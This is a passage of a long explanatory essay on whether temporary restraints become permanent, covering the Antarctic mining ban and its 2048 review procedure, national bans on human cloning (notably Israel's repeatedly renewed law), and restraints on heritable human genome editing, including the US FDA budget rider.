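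Bohlen explained that the government should not "foreclose the right of future generations to make decisions" (Daily Maverick, *Antarctica Day 2024*, 2024). The other governments accepted an easier amendment procedure and a right to leave. On 3 July Bush announced that the United States would sign, saying that the procedure for lifting or amending the ban protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The governments adopted the Protocol on 4 October 1991, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 had ratified it.

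### Articles 7 and 25

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban has no end date. Article 24 forbids reservations, so no government can join the Protocol and exempt itself from the ban as Iceland did with the whaling moratorium.

Article 25 sets out how the Protocol can change. There are two procedures, and the first remains available after 2048.

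| Procedure | Votes to adopt a change | Ratifications to bring it into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, at any time | All Consultative Parties (now 29) | All Consultative Parties |
| Review conference, after 14 January 2048 | A majority of all Parties to the Protocol, including 20 of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 |

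The review conference takes place only if a Consultative Party requests it. One request is enough, and the parties must then hold the conference as soon as practicable.

Summaries often get the majorities slightly wrong. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), an explainer by a coalition of campaign groups, puts the majority for adoption at three-quarters of the Consultative Parties. The Australian government's summary counts only Consultative Parties towards the simple majority, but Article 25 counts every Party to the Protocol.

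After 2048 a change to the ban would be easier to adopt, but all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 would still have to ratify it. There are now 29 Consultative Parties, so those 26 ratifications would also meet the three-quarters requirement. The new procedure therefore removes the veto of only the three governments that have gained a vote since 1991.

An extra requirement applies to mining. The prohibition continues unless a binding legal regime on Antarctic mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Any proposal at a review conference to change Article 7 must therefore include such a regime. The regime must also protect the interests of both the states with territorial claims and the states that reject those claims, which is the problem that took the negotiators of the 1980s so long.

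The exit clause that the United States wanted comes last. If a review conference adopts a change to the mining ban in Article 7 and the change has not entered into force within three years, any Party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice.

### What a state that wanted to mine in 2050 would have to do

A government that wanted to open a mine in 2050 would need a complete mining code to put before the conference. It should start drafting long before 2048, since the last code took six years of formal negotiation. It could revive the 1988 convention, which no state has ratified.

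From 14 January 2048, the government could ask for a conference. There it would need a majority of the Parties and 20 of the 26 votes, so seven of the 26 could block its proposal by voting against it or abstaining.

If a proposal to allow mining were adopted, it would still need ratification by 26 states, any one of which could block it by refusing. The same states took more than six years to ratify the Protocol, even though it was popular. An annex on liability for environmental emergencies, adopted in 2005, had still not entered into force in 2025, and Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) lists the United States, China, India and Japan among the governments that had not approved it. A mining code would probably meet more resistance than either the Protocol or the annex.

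The government could then withdraw. Even if the conference adopted the mining code on the first possible day, the three years would end in January 2051 and the notice period could not end before January 2053. This route therefore cannot lead to lawful mining in 2050.

The right to withdraw also weakens a refusal to ratify. Under the April 1991 draft, one government could have kept the ban in place for everyone by withholding its agreement. Under the final text, if a government refuses to ratify an adopted mining code, the states that want to mine may leave and mine without any code, so that government might decide that regulated mining is the lesser evil. But states can withdraw only after a conference has adopted a change to Article 7, which takes at least 20 votes among the 26, because the Protocol contains no other withdrawal clause.

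A state that left the Protocol would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, which leaves territorial claims unresolved, and a mine in a claimed sector would start a dispute with the claimant. A state that stayed in the Protocol and mined anyway would face compulsory arbitration if another Party brought a case. Neither the dispute nor the arbitration would physically stop a powerful country, but both would make the mine a riskier investment.

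Two routes could still lead to lawful mining in 2050. A conference held soon after January 2048 could adopt a mining code, but three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 original ones, would have to ratify it within about two years. Alternatively, all 29 Consultative Parties could agree on a code and amend the Protocol by the ordinary procedure, which they could do this year.

### Why "expires in 2048" is false and "permanent" says too much

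The mining ban does not expire in 2048, and it would remain in full force after 14 January of that year even if no government acted. The Australian Antarctic Program calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception and traces it to the provision for a review conference.

The Protocol's ban on mining stays in force unless almost all the governments involved act to lift it, but it has been mistaken for a temporary ban since the Protocol was drafted. The Los Angeles Times described the June 1991 draft as a "55-year ban", and a text from the American National Academies said that the Protocol would supersede the mining convention "at least for 50 years". Both descriptions are understandable, since governments had bargained over the figure of fifty years, but they wrongly suggest that mining becomes lawful unless someone acts.

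Calling the ban "permanent" overstates it. When Bush sent the Protocol to the Senate, he called it an "indefinite ban" that could be amended only by unanimous agreement for at least fifty years (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). A House committee explained that year that the United States had accepted an indefinite ban but refused a permanent one, in case it someday needed the minerals. Supporters of the ban sometimes leave this out. Daily Maverick criticizes some commentators for promising that only a consensus could lift the ban after 2048. The Protocol's text does not support that promise, because adopting an amendment requires only majorities and states may then leave.

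The complaint is fair about the text, but a change still cannot enter into force without all 26 of the original states. "Indefinite" is the accurate word because the ban has no end date, but governments can change it through a procedure that strongly favours those who want to keep it.

### Reaffirmations and Russian surveys

In 2016, 25 years after the signing, the 29 Consultative Parties unanimously declared in a resolution their "firm commitment to retain and continue to implement" the ban, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016). The United States, the last to accept the ban in 1991, proposed the resolution. The governments adopted another in Helsinki in 2023. An American embassy official told Daily Maverick that it confirmed the prohibition does not expire in 2048 or any other year. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties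 co-sponsored the paper that led to it.

The ban would have continued without either resolution, so neither extended it. The resolutions show what governments were willing to say in public while mining remained unattractive, but they are weaker evidence of how governments would behave if mining became profitable.

Russia joined in both. Its survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, belongs to a state mineral exploration company and has mapped possible oil and gas deposits off Antarctica while the ban has been in force. Daily Maverick puts the potential at 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons, about fifteen years of global oil consumption, though nobody has shown that companies could extract them at a profit. Russia and South Africa, where the ship stops in port, say that the surveys are scientific research, which Article 7 permits. The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's governing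 coalition, calls them exploration with a view to exploitation.

The treaty governments had already recognised in the 1970s that some geological research used methods "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. They distinguished the two by researchers' duty to give advance notice and make their observations freely available. By that standard, the best test of the Russian surveys would be whether other countries' scientists can obtain the data. The surveys do not show that Russia plans to drill, but because of them Russia may know much more by 2048 than the other Consultative Parties about what a mining code would be worth.

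Some academics want to close the gap before then. In 2022 Alan Hemmings and Patrick Flamm proposed that the Consultative Parties bind themselves never to extract Antarctic oil and gas, leaving other minerals under the present ban. That would need consensus, which has been hard to get for new protections of any kind. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the 29 governments met in Hiroshima in May 2026 and released their minutes in record time, a step towards openness that Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that later in the year the separate commission for Antarctic marine life failed for the tenth year running to agree on a new protected area. ASOC takes some comfort from such failures, because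 governments that cannot agree on a marine reserve are unlikely to agree on a mining code.

### Did a provisional restraint harden, or did governments just make a new treaty?

In 1977 governments adopted a recommendation suspending Antarctic mining until they had rules for it. They extended the suspension in 1988 and later replaced it with a prohibition that has no end date and remains in force.

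Someone could object that the temporary restraint did not turn into the ban. The restraint of the 1970s was a recommendation, while the Protocol is a treaty that 26 governments negotiated, signed and ratified. They chose to ban mining for reasons that had little to do with the earlier pause. On this view, the Protocol was an open-ended prohibition from the start, like the 1963 nuclear test treaty.

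The objection is right about the Protocol itself, but it leaves out the circumstances in which governments chose it. The 1963 treaty followed a return to testing, whereas Antarctica had no mining when Hawke changed his policy. By 1991, governments had been asking companies to stay away for fourteen years, so the prohibition did not require anyone to close a mine or compensate a licence holder.

It is uncertain how much the restraint did to keep mining out of Antarctica. Companies were making inquiries in 1970, and a few exploratory wells might have created an industry with investments to protect. But experts in 1979 thought commercial mining was unlikely anyway, so there might have been none even without the restraint. The restraint probably mattered more to the diplomats, who could spend eleven years on the mining convention without being forced to settle sooner. During that time, public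 opinion turned against the mining that the convention was meant to regulate.

The objection limits what the case can show. Failure to agree kept the whaling limits at zero, but in Antarctica it would have left only an appeal, tied to a failed convention, that any government could have ignored. Turning that appeal into a prohibition took a further decision, which the United States alone was able to delay in June 1991. The governments that agreed to wait in 1977 were preparing for regulated mining, and the pause gave their successors time to decide against it.

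## Why are the bans on cloning human beings still in place?

Most legislatures that dealt with human cloning banned it outright within a few years of learning that it might be possible. By contrast, governments asked companies to stay out of Antarctica for fourteen years before banning mining there. A few legislatures gave their cloning bans an expiry date, and Israel's ban has now reached its expiry date five times.

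### One technique with two uses

Human cloning became a political question in February 1997, when Ian Wilmut's group in Scotland announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. It took 277 cloned embryos to produce one lamb, according to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Human Cloning* (2006).

To make a cloned human embryo, a scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg then divides, it becomes an embryo with the same nuclear DNA as the person who supplied the body cell.

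In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus, and the child would be a kind of delayed identical twin of the donor. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, the embryo stays in the laboratory, and scientists take stem cells from it after a few days. They hope to grow tissue that the donor's immune system would not reject.

Reproductive and research cloning both start with making a cloned embryo, so lawmakers have to choose which step to ban. A law against transferring the embryo to a uterus still allows research cloning, while a law against making the embryo stops both. Several attempts to ban reproductive cloning failed because legislators could not agree about research cloning.

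### Bans with no end date

In January 1998, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol allows no exceptions and has no end date.

In 2001, a British court ruled that the country's existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Within weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Research cloning remained possible under licence, and scientists in Newcastle received permission for it in 2004. Parliament later repealed the 2001 Act only because it had moved the ban into a broader law on embryos.

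In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to cover research cloning too. After more than three years, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Russia extends human cloning ban* (2009), the declaration calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "contrary to human dignity". Governments that allow research cloning can say that it is not contrary to human dignity.

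### American proposals that never became law

In June 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that advised President Clinton, recommended a federal law against creating a child by cloning, with a sunset clause so that Congress would have to revisit the question after three to five years. Clinton sent Congress a bill with a five-year term, but it did not pass.

Interest revived in January 1998, when Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he intended to clone a human being. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed a ten-year ban on implanting cloned embryos, while Republican senators wanted a ban with no end date that would also have stopped research cloning. The Congressional Research Service reports that medical organisations, biotechnology companies and many scientists opposed legislation, and Congress did not enact a ban.

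In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended a ban on reproductive cloning with substantial penalties. They thought Congress should reconsider the ban within five years and leave research cloning legal. Six months later the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, also called unanimously for a ban on reproductive cloning. It split on research cloning, recommending a four-year moratorium by 10 votes to 7.

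The House of Representatives passed a bill to ban cloning for both reproduction and research, but it stalled in the Senate. Supporters argued that any cloning research would inevitably lead to a cloned baby, while critics argued that the bill would cut patients off from new treatments. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law, so Congress did not ban reproductive cloning, even though almost none of its members defended it.

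The four-year moratorium, which was never enacted, would have ended in about 2006. That year, scientists at Harvard and the University of California in San Francisco were preparing to clone human embryos, though the Harvard group had needed more than two years to get approval from eight boards and committees. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

### What restrains cloning in the United States

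The United States still has no general statute against reproductive cloning. The main federal obstacle is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which claimed jurisdiction in 1998 over clinical research using cloning to create a human being. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) describes the agency's reasoning that the cloned material is a drug or a biological product. Some lawyers doubted that a court would agree, since pregnancy is not a disease and a clinic would be trying to create a life rather than treat a patient.

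No court has had to rule on the bans. In 2001 the FDA investigated a West Virginia laboratory run by Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. The following year Clonaid claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never offered proof.

Since 1996, Congress has also attached a rider to each year's budget that bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Each rider lasts one year, so the ban has lasted only because Congress has renewed it about thirty times. It does not affect private clinics, most of which receive no federal research money.

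Some states have their own bans. California passed a five-year moratorium on reproductive cloning in 1997 and replaced it in 2002, shortly before it was due to expire, with a ban that has no end date. This is one of the few clear cases of a temporary cloning law becoming permanent.

### Israel's five renewals

Hagai Merom, a member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, proposed a ban after reports about Dolly and rumours of experiments on cloning people, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. The Knesset passed it unanimously in December 1998. *Middle East*, a collection of the region's cloning laws, translates the law's purpose as setting "a prescribed period of five years" without such interventions while the country examined their moral, legal, social and scientific aspects. The penalty was two years in prison, according to JTA's *Israel's Knesset passed a law barring human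 cloning*, and later rose to four.

Gali Ben-Or, a lawyer at Israel's justice ministry, later told a Knesset committee that the drafters had taken the term of the law's sunset clause from the moratorium of three to five years proposed under Clinton. Congress never enacted the American clause.

The English text of the Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) also forbids creating a person from eggs or sperm with a deliberate, permanent genetic change. Only this second ban has an exception. The health minister may permit certain kinds of change by regulation if an advisory committee recommends it and the minister finds no harm to human dignity. No minister has used this power.

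| Enacted | Length | Ran until | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Five years | January 2004 | |
| March 2004 | Five years | 1 March 2009, then 24 May because of an election | Stated purpose becomes preventing reproductive cloning; research cloning clearly separated |
| October 2009 | Seven years | May 2016 | Government had asked for five years |
| May 2016 | Four years | 23 May 2020 | |
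| July 2020 | Four years | 29 May 2024 | |
| May 2024 | Five years in the government's bill | 31 May 2029 in the government's bill | Germline clause extended to cells other than eggs and sperm |

Israel had no law against cloning for almost three months in 2004 and nearly five months in 2009 because the Knesset was late to renew its ban. The 2020 renewal also came after the printed expiry date, although the automatic extension that follows an election may have covered part of that gap. During the 2009 gap, an official asked a Knesset committee whether the lack of a law meant that everything was allowed or that everything was forbidden. The committee's legal adviser, Nira Lamai-Rachlevsky, answered that everything was allowed. Ben-Or thought the rules on medical experiments would still have applied. Nobody is known to have tried to clone a human being during these gaps.

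### The argument over a permanent law

Israeli legislators have considered removing the expiry date at least twice. In January 2004 the science committee approved a text without the five-year term the government wanted, and the health and science ministers filed an objection to restore it, according to Hayadan, an Israeli science news site. Traubman's *The politics of cloning* called the contest a draw, with cloning forbidden for now but perhaps not later.

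The fullest debate took place in September 2009, and the Knesset's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 13 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2009), record an unusually direct explanation of the purpose of an expiry date. Michel Revel, a biologist who chaired the national bioethics council, argued that a permanent ban would frighten scientists away from the whole field, including stem cell research. No young researcher would risk a career on a subject the state had declared taboo, he said, and no foundation would fund it. He opposed reproductive cloning himself because it did not work safely in animals.

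The committee's chair, Meir Sheetrit, asked why the Knesset could not pass a permanent law and change it if the science improved. Arik Zuckert, who ran research at the Hadassah hospital, replied that amending a law is much harder than letting a temporary one come up for discussion when it expires. Mali Polishuk, who had chaired the committee in 2004, said she wanted changing the law to be harder.

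Ben-Or defended the expiry date, saying that nobody would have reopened a permanent law, whereas the 2004 renewal had given the Knesset a chance to make clear that research cloning was legal. Polishuk objected that the 2009 renewal was different, because the government had proposed no changes despite five years of new science and few people had come to the hearing. Hedva Eyal of the Haifa feminist centre Isha L'Isha, who presented a paper signed by 21 scientists, thought it absurd to take a firm position for only five years at a time. She also pointed out that ten years under the ban had not hurt Israeli science.

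Scientists persuaded the committee to keep Israel's cloning law temporary, according to Siegel-Itzkovich's report on the vote for the Jerusalem Post. Their evidence was thin, because nobody could observe what a permanent ban would have done. According to Cook's *Israeli Knesset extends moratorium on human cloning*, Israel ranked second in the world for publications on human embryonic stem cells up to 2005. This shows that good research is possible under a temporary ban, but it might also have been possible under a permanent ban limited to reproductive cloning.

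The government made the same case fifteen years later. In the notes to its 2024 bill, it argued that a new method might appear within four or five years, so the Knesset should extend the law briefly and not make it permanent. The notes also describe the repeated review of the law as a model that academics abroad have praised. But only one legislator attended when the science committee met in July 2024 to discuss the advisory committee's reports, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2024). The previous Knesset had never set up a science committee, so nobody had discussed the report for 2021.

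At the same meeting, Lamai-Rachlevsky mentioned that the law, by then twenty-five years old, was now formally labeled a temporary provision. She attributed the earlier lack of that label to a small historical flaw. As of October 2026 the law is still in force, and it will next expire in May 2029 if the Knesset kept the date in the bill.

Formally, Israel's ban has become entrenched through renewal. It is still easier to end than the whaling moratorium, because its opponents would only have to block a renewal vote. They have never tried, and the delays in 2004 and 2009 happened because officials missed deadlines. The only serious disagreement in the Knesset was between those who wanted a ban for a few years and those who wanted a permanent one, and both groups voted to renew.

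### Russia and Australia

Russia's ban on human cloning also had an expiry date at first. The 2002 ban expired in June 2007, and the lower house of parliament did not renew it for nearly three years. A deputy health minister had warned that without a ban foreign scientists might come to Russia to clone people, according to The Moscow Times' *Human Cloning Ban Extended* (2010). In 2009 the health minister had spoken of another five years, but the bill that passed in March 2010 set no end date. The ban was to last until a federal law regulated human cloning, so it would now continue if parliament did nothing.

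In Australia, a review clause led to a change in the law. In 2002 parliament banned cloning for both reproduction and research, and required an independent review within about three years. The reviewers, led by the retired judge John Lockhart, recommended in December 2005 that the ban on reproductive cloning stay but that scientists be allowed to clone embryos for research under licence. Parliament agreed a year later in a free vote, with the Senate voting 34 to 32 in favour. A second review in 2011 left both rules in place.

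Cloning for reproduction remains illegal. The Queensland Government's *Research Involving Human Embryos and Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Regulation* (2025) took effect in September 2025 and expires in 2035 under a general rule on the state's regulations, but its expiry does not affect the ban.

Both Australian bans would have stayed if Parliament had done nothing. Parliament lifted the ban on research cloning because scientists wanted to do the research, and the review gave them a report that legislators could turn into a bill. The reviewers also looked at reproductive cloning, but nobody with comparable influence was asking for it to be allowed.

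### Have the bans outlived their reasons?

If the bans remain because of safety, that reason still holds. The National Research Council found widespread defects in all five mammal species that scientists had cloned by 2002. People who planned to clone humans anyway argued that fertility clinics handled embryos better than animal laboratories did and could screen out bad ones. The council replied that cloning itself caused many of the defects, that existing tests did not look for them, and that many appeared only late in pregnancy or after birth. Prospective parents also could not accept the risk on everyone's behalf, since the child would bear most of it.

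Scientists had not yet cloned a monkey from a body cell at that time. A team in Shanghai did so in 2018, and the results since then are the best available guide to what human cloning would involve.

| Announced | Donor cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fetal | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| 2018 | Adult | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which died soon after birth |
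| 2019 | From a gene-edited monkey | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| 2024 | Fetal, with the cells that form the placenta replaced | 11 | 7 | 1 |

The 2024 animal, a rhesus monkey, was healthy at more than two years old. Faulty placentas are a common cause of failure in cloning, so the scientists had replaced the cells that would have formed its placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo. One birth is too few to establish a success rate. The team had made 113 embryos to get the 11 it transferred. At the 2019 rate, a clinic would need to implant embryos in 65 women for five births. Most people who want to clone a human want to copy someone already born, but the attempt to clone monkeys from adult cells produced no surviving animal.

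The Israeli government reached the same conclusion in 2024. The notes to its bill report no breakthrough in cloning a whole human being and describe the procedure as still unsafe and unethical.

Many supporters of the bans have other reasons, which better results in monkeys would not answer. The Council of Europe's protocol bans cloning on the grounds that deliberately creating a person as a copy of someone else treats that person as an instrument and violates human dignity. Other critics worry about the child's sense of identity or about turning children into products. Mordechai Halperin, the Israeli health ministry's head of medical ethics, asked whether, under religious law, the father of a cloned child would be the man who supplied the cell or that man's own father.

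The objections at the 2009 hearing drew equally firm replies. Revel said that genes do not fix a personality, so nobody could copy a person, and that cloning might one day help couples in which both partners were infertile and did not want donated eggs or sperm. Halperin, despite his own religious objection, said he had never heard a logical reason why cloning was wrong in itself. David Heyd, a philosopher, recalled that people had once condemned heart transplants and test-tube babies just as strongly, and he expected opposition to some aspects of cloning to fade too. Eyal answered that surrogacy, another of Heyd's examples, had become accepted but still harmed the women involved. She has a point, since people can get used to a practice without answering the case against it.

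For now, people who consider cloning unsafe and people who consider it wrong in itself can vote for the same ban. This helps the ban last, but makes it hard to know what would happen if cloning became safe. Officials at Israel's health ministry said in 2009 that they would reconsider the ban in that case. Sheetrit, who had just agreed to keep the law temporary, told the Jerusalem Post that cloning people would still be wrong. The Knesset might then divide on the question for the first time. A deadlock would end the ban under the present law because it is temporary, whereas in Britain or a state that has ratified the Council of Europe's protocol, the ban would remain.

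Such a vote may be a long way off, because so few people want the procedure. Polishuk asked the scientists in 2009 why, if a temporary law encouraged research, no one had applied to do cloning. Heyd answered that the technology was not ready. Infertile couples can also use donated eggs, donated sperm or surrogacy, which work far more often and are legal in many countries, so there may be little demand for cloning even when the technology is ready.

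## Has the restraint on heritable genome editing become permanent?

Almost nobody wants a cloned child, but many people carry an inherited disease they don't want to pass on. Editing the genes of embryos could in principle help some of them, so the restraints on it may face more pressure than the cloning bans have. Governments adopted many of the legal bans before anyone could edit an embryo accurately, and scientists have called several times since 2015 for a temporary halt.

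### Editing a patient and editing a family line

In body-cell (somatic) editing, doctors change the DNA of some of a patient's own cells, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a rare and dangerous metabolic disease (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Regulators treat somatic editing as ordinary medicine that needs careful testing.

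Heritable editing, also called germline editing, means editing sperm, eggs or an embryo to start a pregnancy. The child would carry the change in most or all of its cells, including its own eggs or sperm, and could pass it to descendants. Some countries let scientists edit embryos that they never implant, usually for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. The restraints discussed here mostly do not cover that research.

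Patients whose body cells have been edited can still pass the original mutation to their children. But most couples at risk can already avoid this by having a clinic test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implant one without the mutation. Heritable editing would help only the few couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo, for example because both partners have the same recessive disease, so demand for it to prevent disease is probably small. Demand for children with chosen traits might be larger, and Hunt reports that much of the public's scepticism comes from fear of such "designer babies".

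### Bans older than CRISPR

The main international ban on heritable genome editing is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention. Governments signed it in April 1997, fifteen years before scientists developed CRISPR as a gene-editing tool. The 1998 cloning protocol was added to the same convention.

Article 13 allows people to change the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. Because this second condition concerns only aims, it does not prohibit treatments such as chemotherapy, which may damage a patient's eggs or sperm as a side effect.

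Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, which bans heritable genome editing, has no end date. The convention has a review clause, but the ban stays in force if a review changes nothing. After CRISPR was developed, the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 and concluded that the conditions for modifying it had not been met.

About thirty states have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, but both have their own bans. Germany's dates from 1990, and British law lets clinics implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, with one exception Parliament made in 2015.

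*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), the fullest count of national rules, covers 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant policies. Of those 96, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country expressly permitted the practice.

Hunt's article refers to "the law in 70 countries", which matches the survey's figure for bans without exceptions and probably comes from it. "Law" is a little strong, because the survey also counted guidelines, some of which carry no penalty. The survey is six years old, and at least two countries on opposite sides of the question, China and South Africa, have since changed their rules.

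### Calls for a pause, and one scientist who ignored them

In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers stated that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in the clinic until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society that the use was appropriate. They were proposing a conditional moratorium, though they avoided the word. Press summaries often kept only the safety condition, as did Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

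In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, partly because CRISPR can cause large unintended changes in embryos. It cuts both strands of the DNA, and in several studies embryos lost long stretches of DNA or possibly a whole chromosome. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and he has since been released.

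Chinese guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they lacked criminal penalties. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. China thus responded to the scandal with a prohibition that has no end date, while scientists elsewhere called for a pause.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues). Some of them had also signed the 2015 statement, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019).

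"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing," a 2019 article reprinted by UNAM Global, lists several reasons for its proposal. He Jiankui had gone ahead with heritable editing, and scientists who apparently knew of his work had not done enough to stop him. Interest in genetic enhancement was growing. Some commentators thought that a 2017 report by the American academies and a 2018 summit statement had weakened the requirement for broad consensus. Nobody had set up a way for countries to discuss whether heritable editing might ever be appropriate.

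The group proposed a halt of about five years on all clinical uses of heritable editing, with laboratory research and body-cell editing exempt. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* describes the delay as time for public debate and for improving the technique. Afterwards, any country could allow a particular use if it first announced its intention, consulted other countries, showed that the medical case was strong and found that its own society broadly agreed.

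The proposed moratorium would rely on voluntary national pledges instead of a treaty, according to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*. The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing* reports that there would be no explicit penalty for breaking a pledge. The absolute ban would expire after five years, but the conditions for allowing the practice would not, so a country that then did nothing would still prohibit heritable genome editing.

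### Why the academies did not sign up

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, supported the 2019 call. The heads of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society pointed to an international commission that would work out standards, but did not simply endorse the call, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign the call but supported the academies' work on standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published*.

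Opponents of a formal moratorium also thought that doctors were not ready to implant edited embryos, but they disagreed with its supporters about what scientists should do in the meantime. The American academies had described in 2017 the conditions under which a trial might be acceptable, and the organisers of the 2018 summit had asked for a responsible path towards trials. A moratorium would have fitted poorly with that work, because its supporters in 2019 wanted countries to decide whether to allow heritable editing before anyone planned how to do it.

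A critic quoted by Progress Educational Trust objected that a moratorium would not have deterred He, which is probably right, since existing rules had not. But a formal halt might have influenced colleagues who had heard of his plans, because they would have had a clearer rule to cite and perhaps somewhere to report them.

In its 2020 standards, the academies' commission found that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough to attempt a pregnancy, and it described how first uses might proceed for serious single-gene diseases in couples with few or no other options. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". By then scientists on both sides were giving governments nearly the same practical advice.

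The proposed five-year moratorium would have ended in March 2024, but no international body had adopted it, so there was no rule to expire or renew. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium.

The proposed moratorium was twice as long as the one proposed in 2019, but it came from different people, so it should not be counted as a renewal. The organisations that proposed it also have an interest in the matter, because their members develop treatments for patients' body cells and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. Edward Lanphier, then the chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2015, when he and several colleagues urged scientists not to edit human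 embryos at all.

### An American ban with a one-year term

The United States has no statute that makes heritable editing a crime. Its main restraint is a rider on the FDA's annual funding, separate from the budget rider on embryo research. Congress first passed the FDA rider in December 2015, two weeks after the Washington summit, and has renewed it for every budget year since.

The rider's effect depends on how drug trials start. A company that wants to test a new treatment in people applies to the FDA and may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The 2026 version of the rider (U.S. Congress, 2026) forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application for research on embryos that scientists deliberately create or alter to carry a heritable genetic change.

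Barring the agency from responding could, on its own, have let trials go ahead, because the agency would also have been unable to object. Congress therefore added that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the thirty-day review period never begins and no trial can lawfully start.

The rider also covers procedures that replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after such a procedure, for which he had implanted the embryo in Mexico. When he sought to develop the technique in the United States, the FDA told him in 2017 that Congress had barred the agency from considering his application. Britain had legalised a similar treatment in 2015.

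The rider formally has a sunset clause because it expires with each year's appropriations. Its opponents have had a chance to remove it every year. They came closest in May 2019, when a House subcommittee drafted a spending bill without it, but the full committee restored it the following month. They have had little success since.

The rider has lasted largely because of its place in the budget. Anyone who wants to remove it has to change a bill that also pays for farm programmes and food inspection, and few legislators would risk delaying that bill over embryo editing. When Congress cannot agree on a budget, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the old spending on the old terms, so the rider stays in force without anyone proposing or defending it.

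That is the position in late 2026. The 2026 act became law in November 2025 (The Lobby News, *H.R. 5371*) and covered spending through September 2026. On 2 September 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap that runs until 11 December (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) continues spending "under the authority and conditions" of the 2026 acts. It excludes some provisions of several other spending acts but none from the one that funds the FDA, so the rider remained in force at the start of December. On 3 December Congress was still negotiating over another stopgap (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

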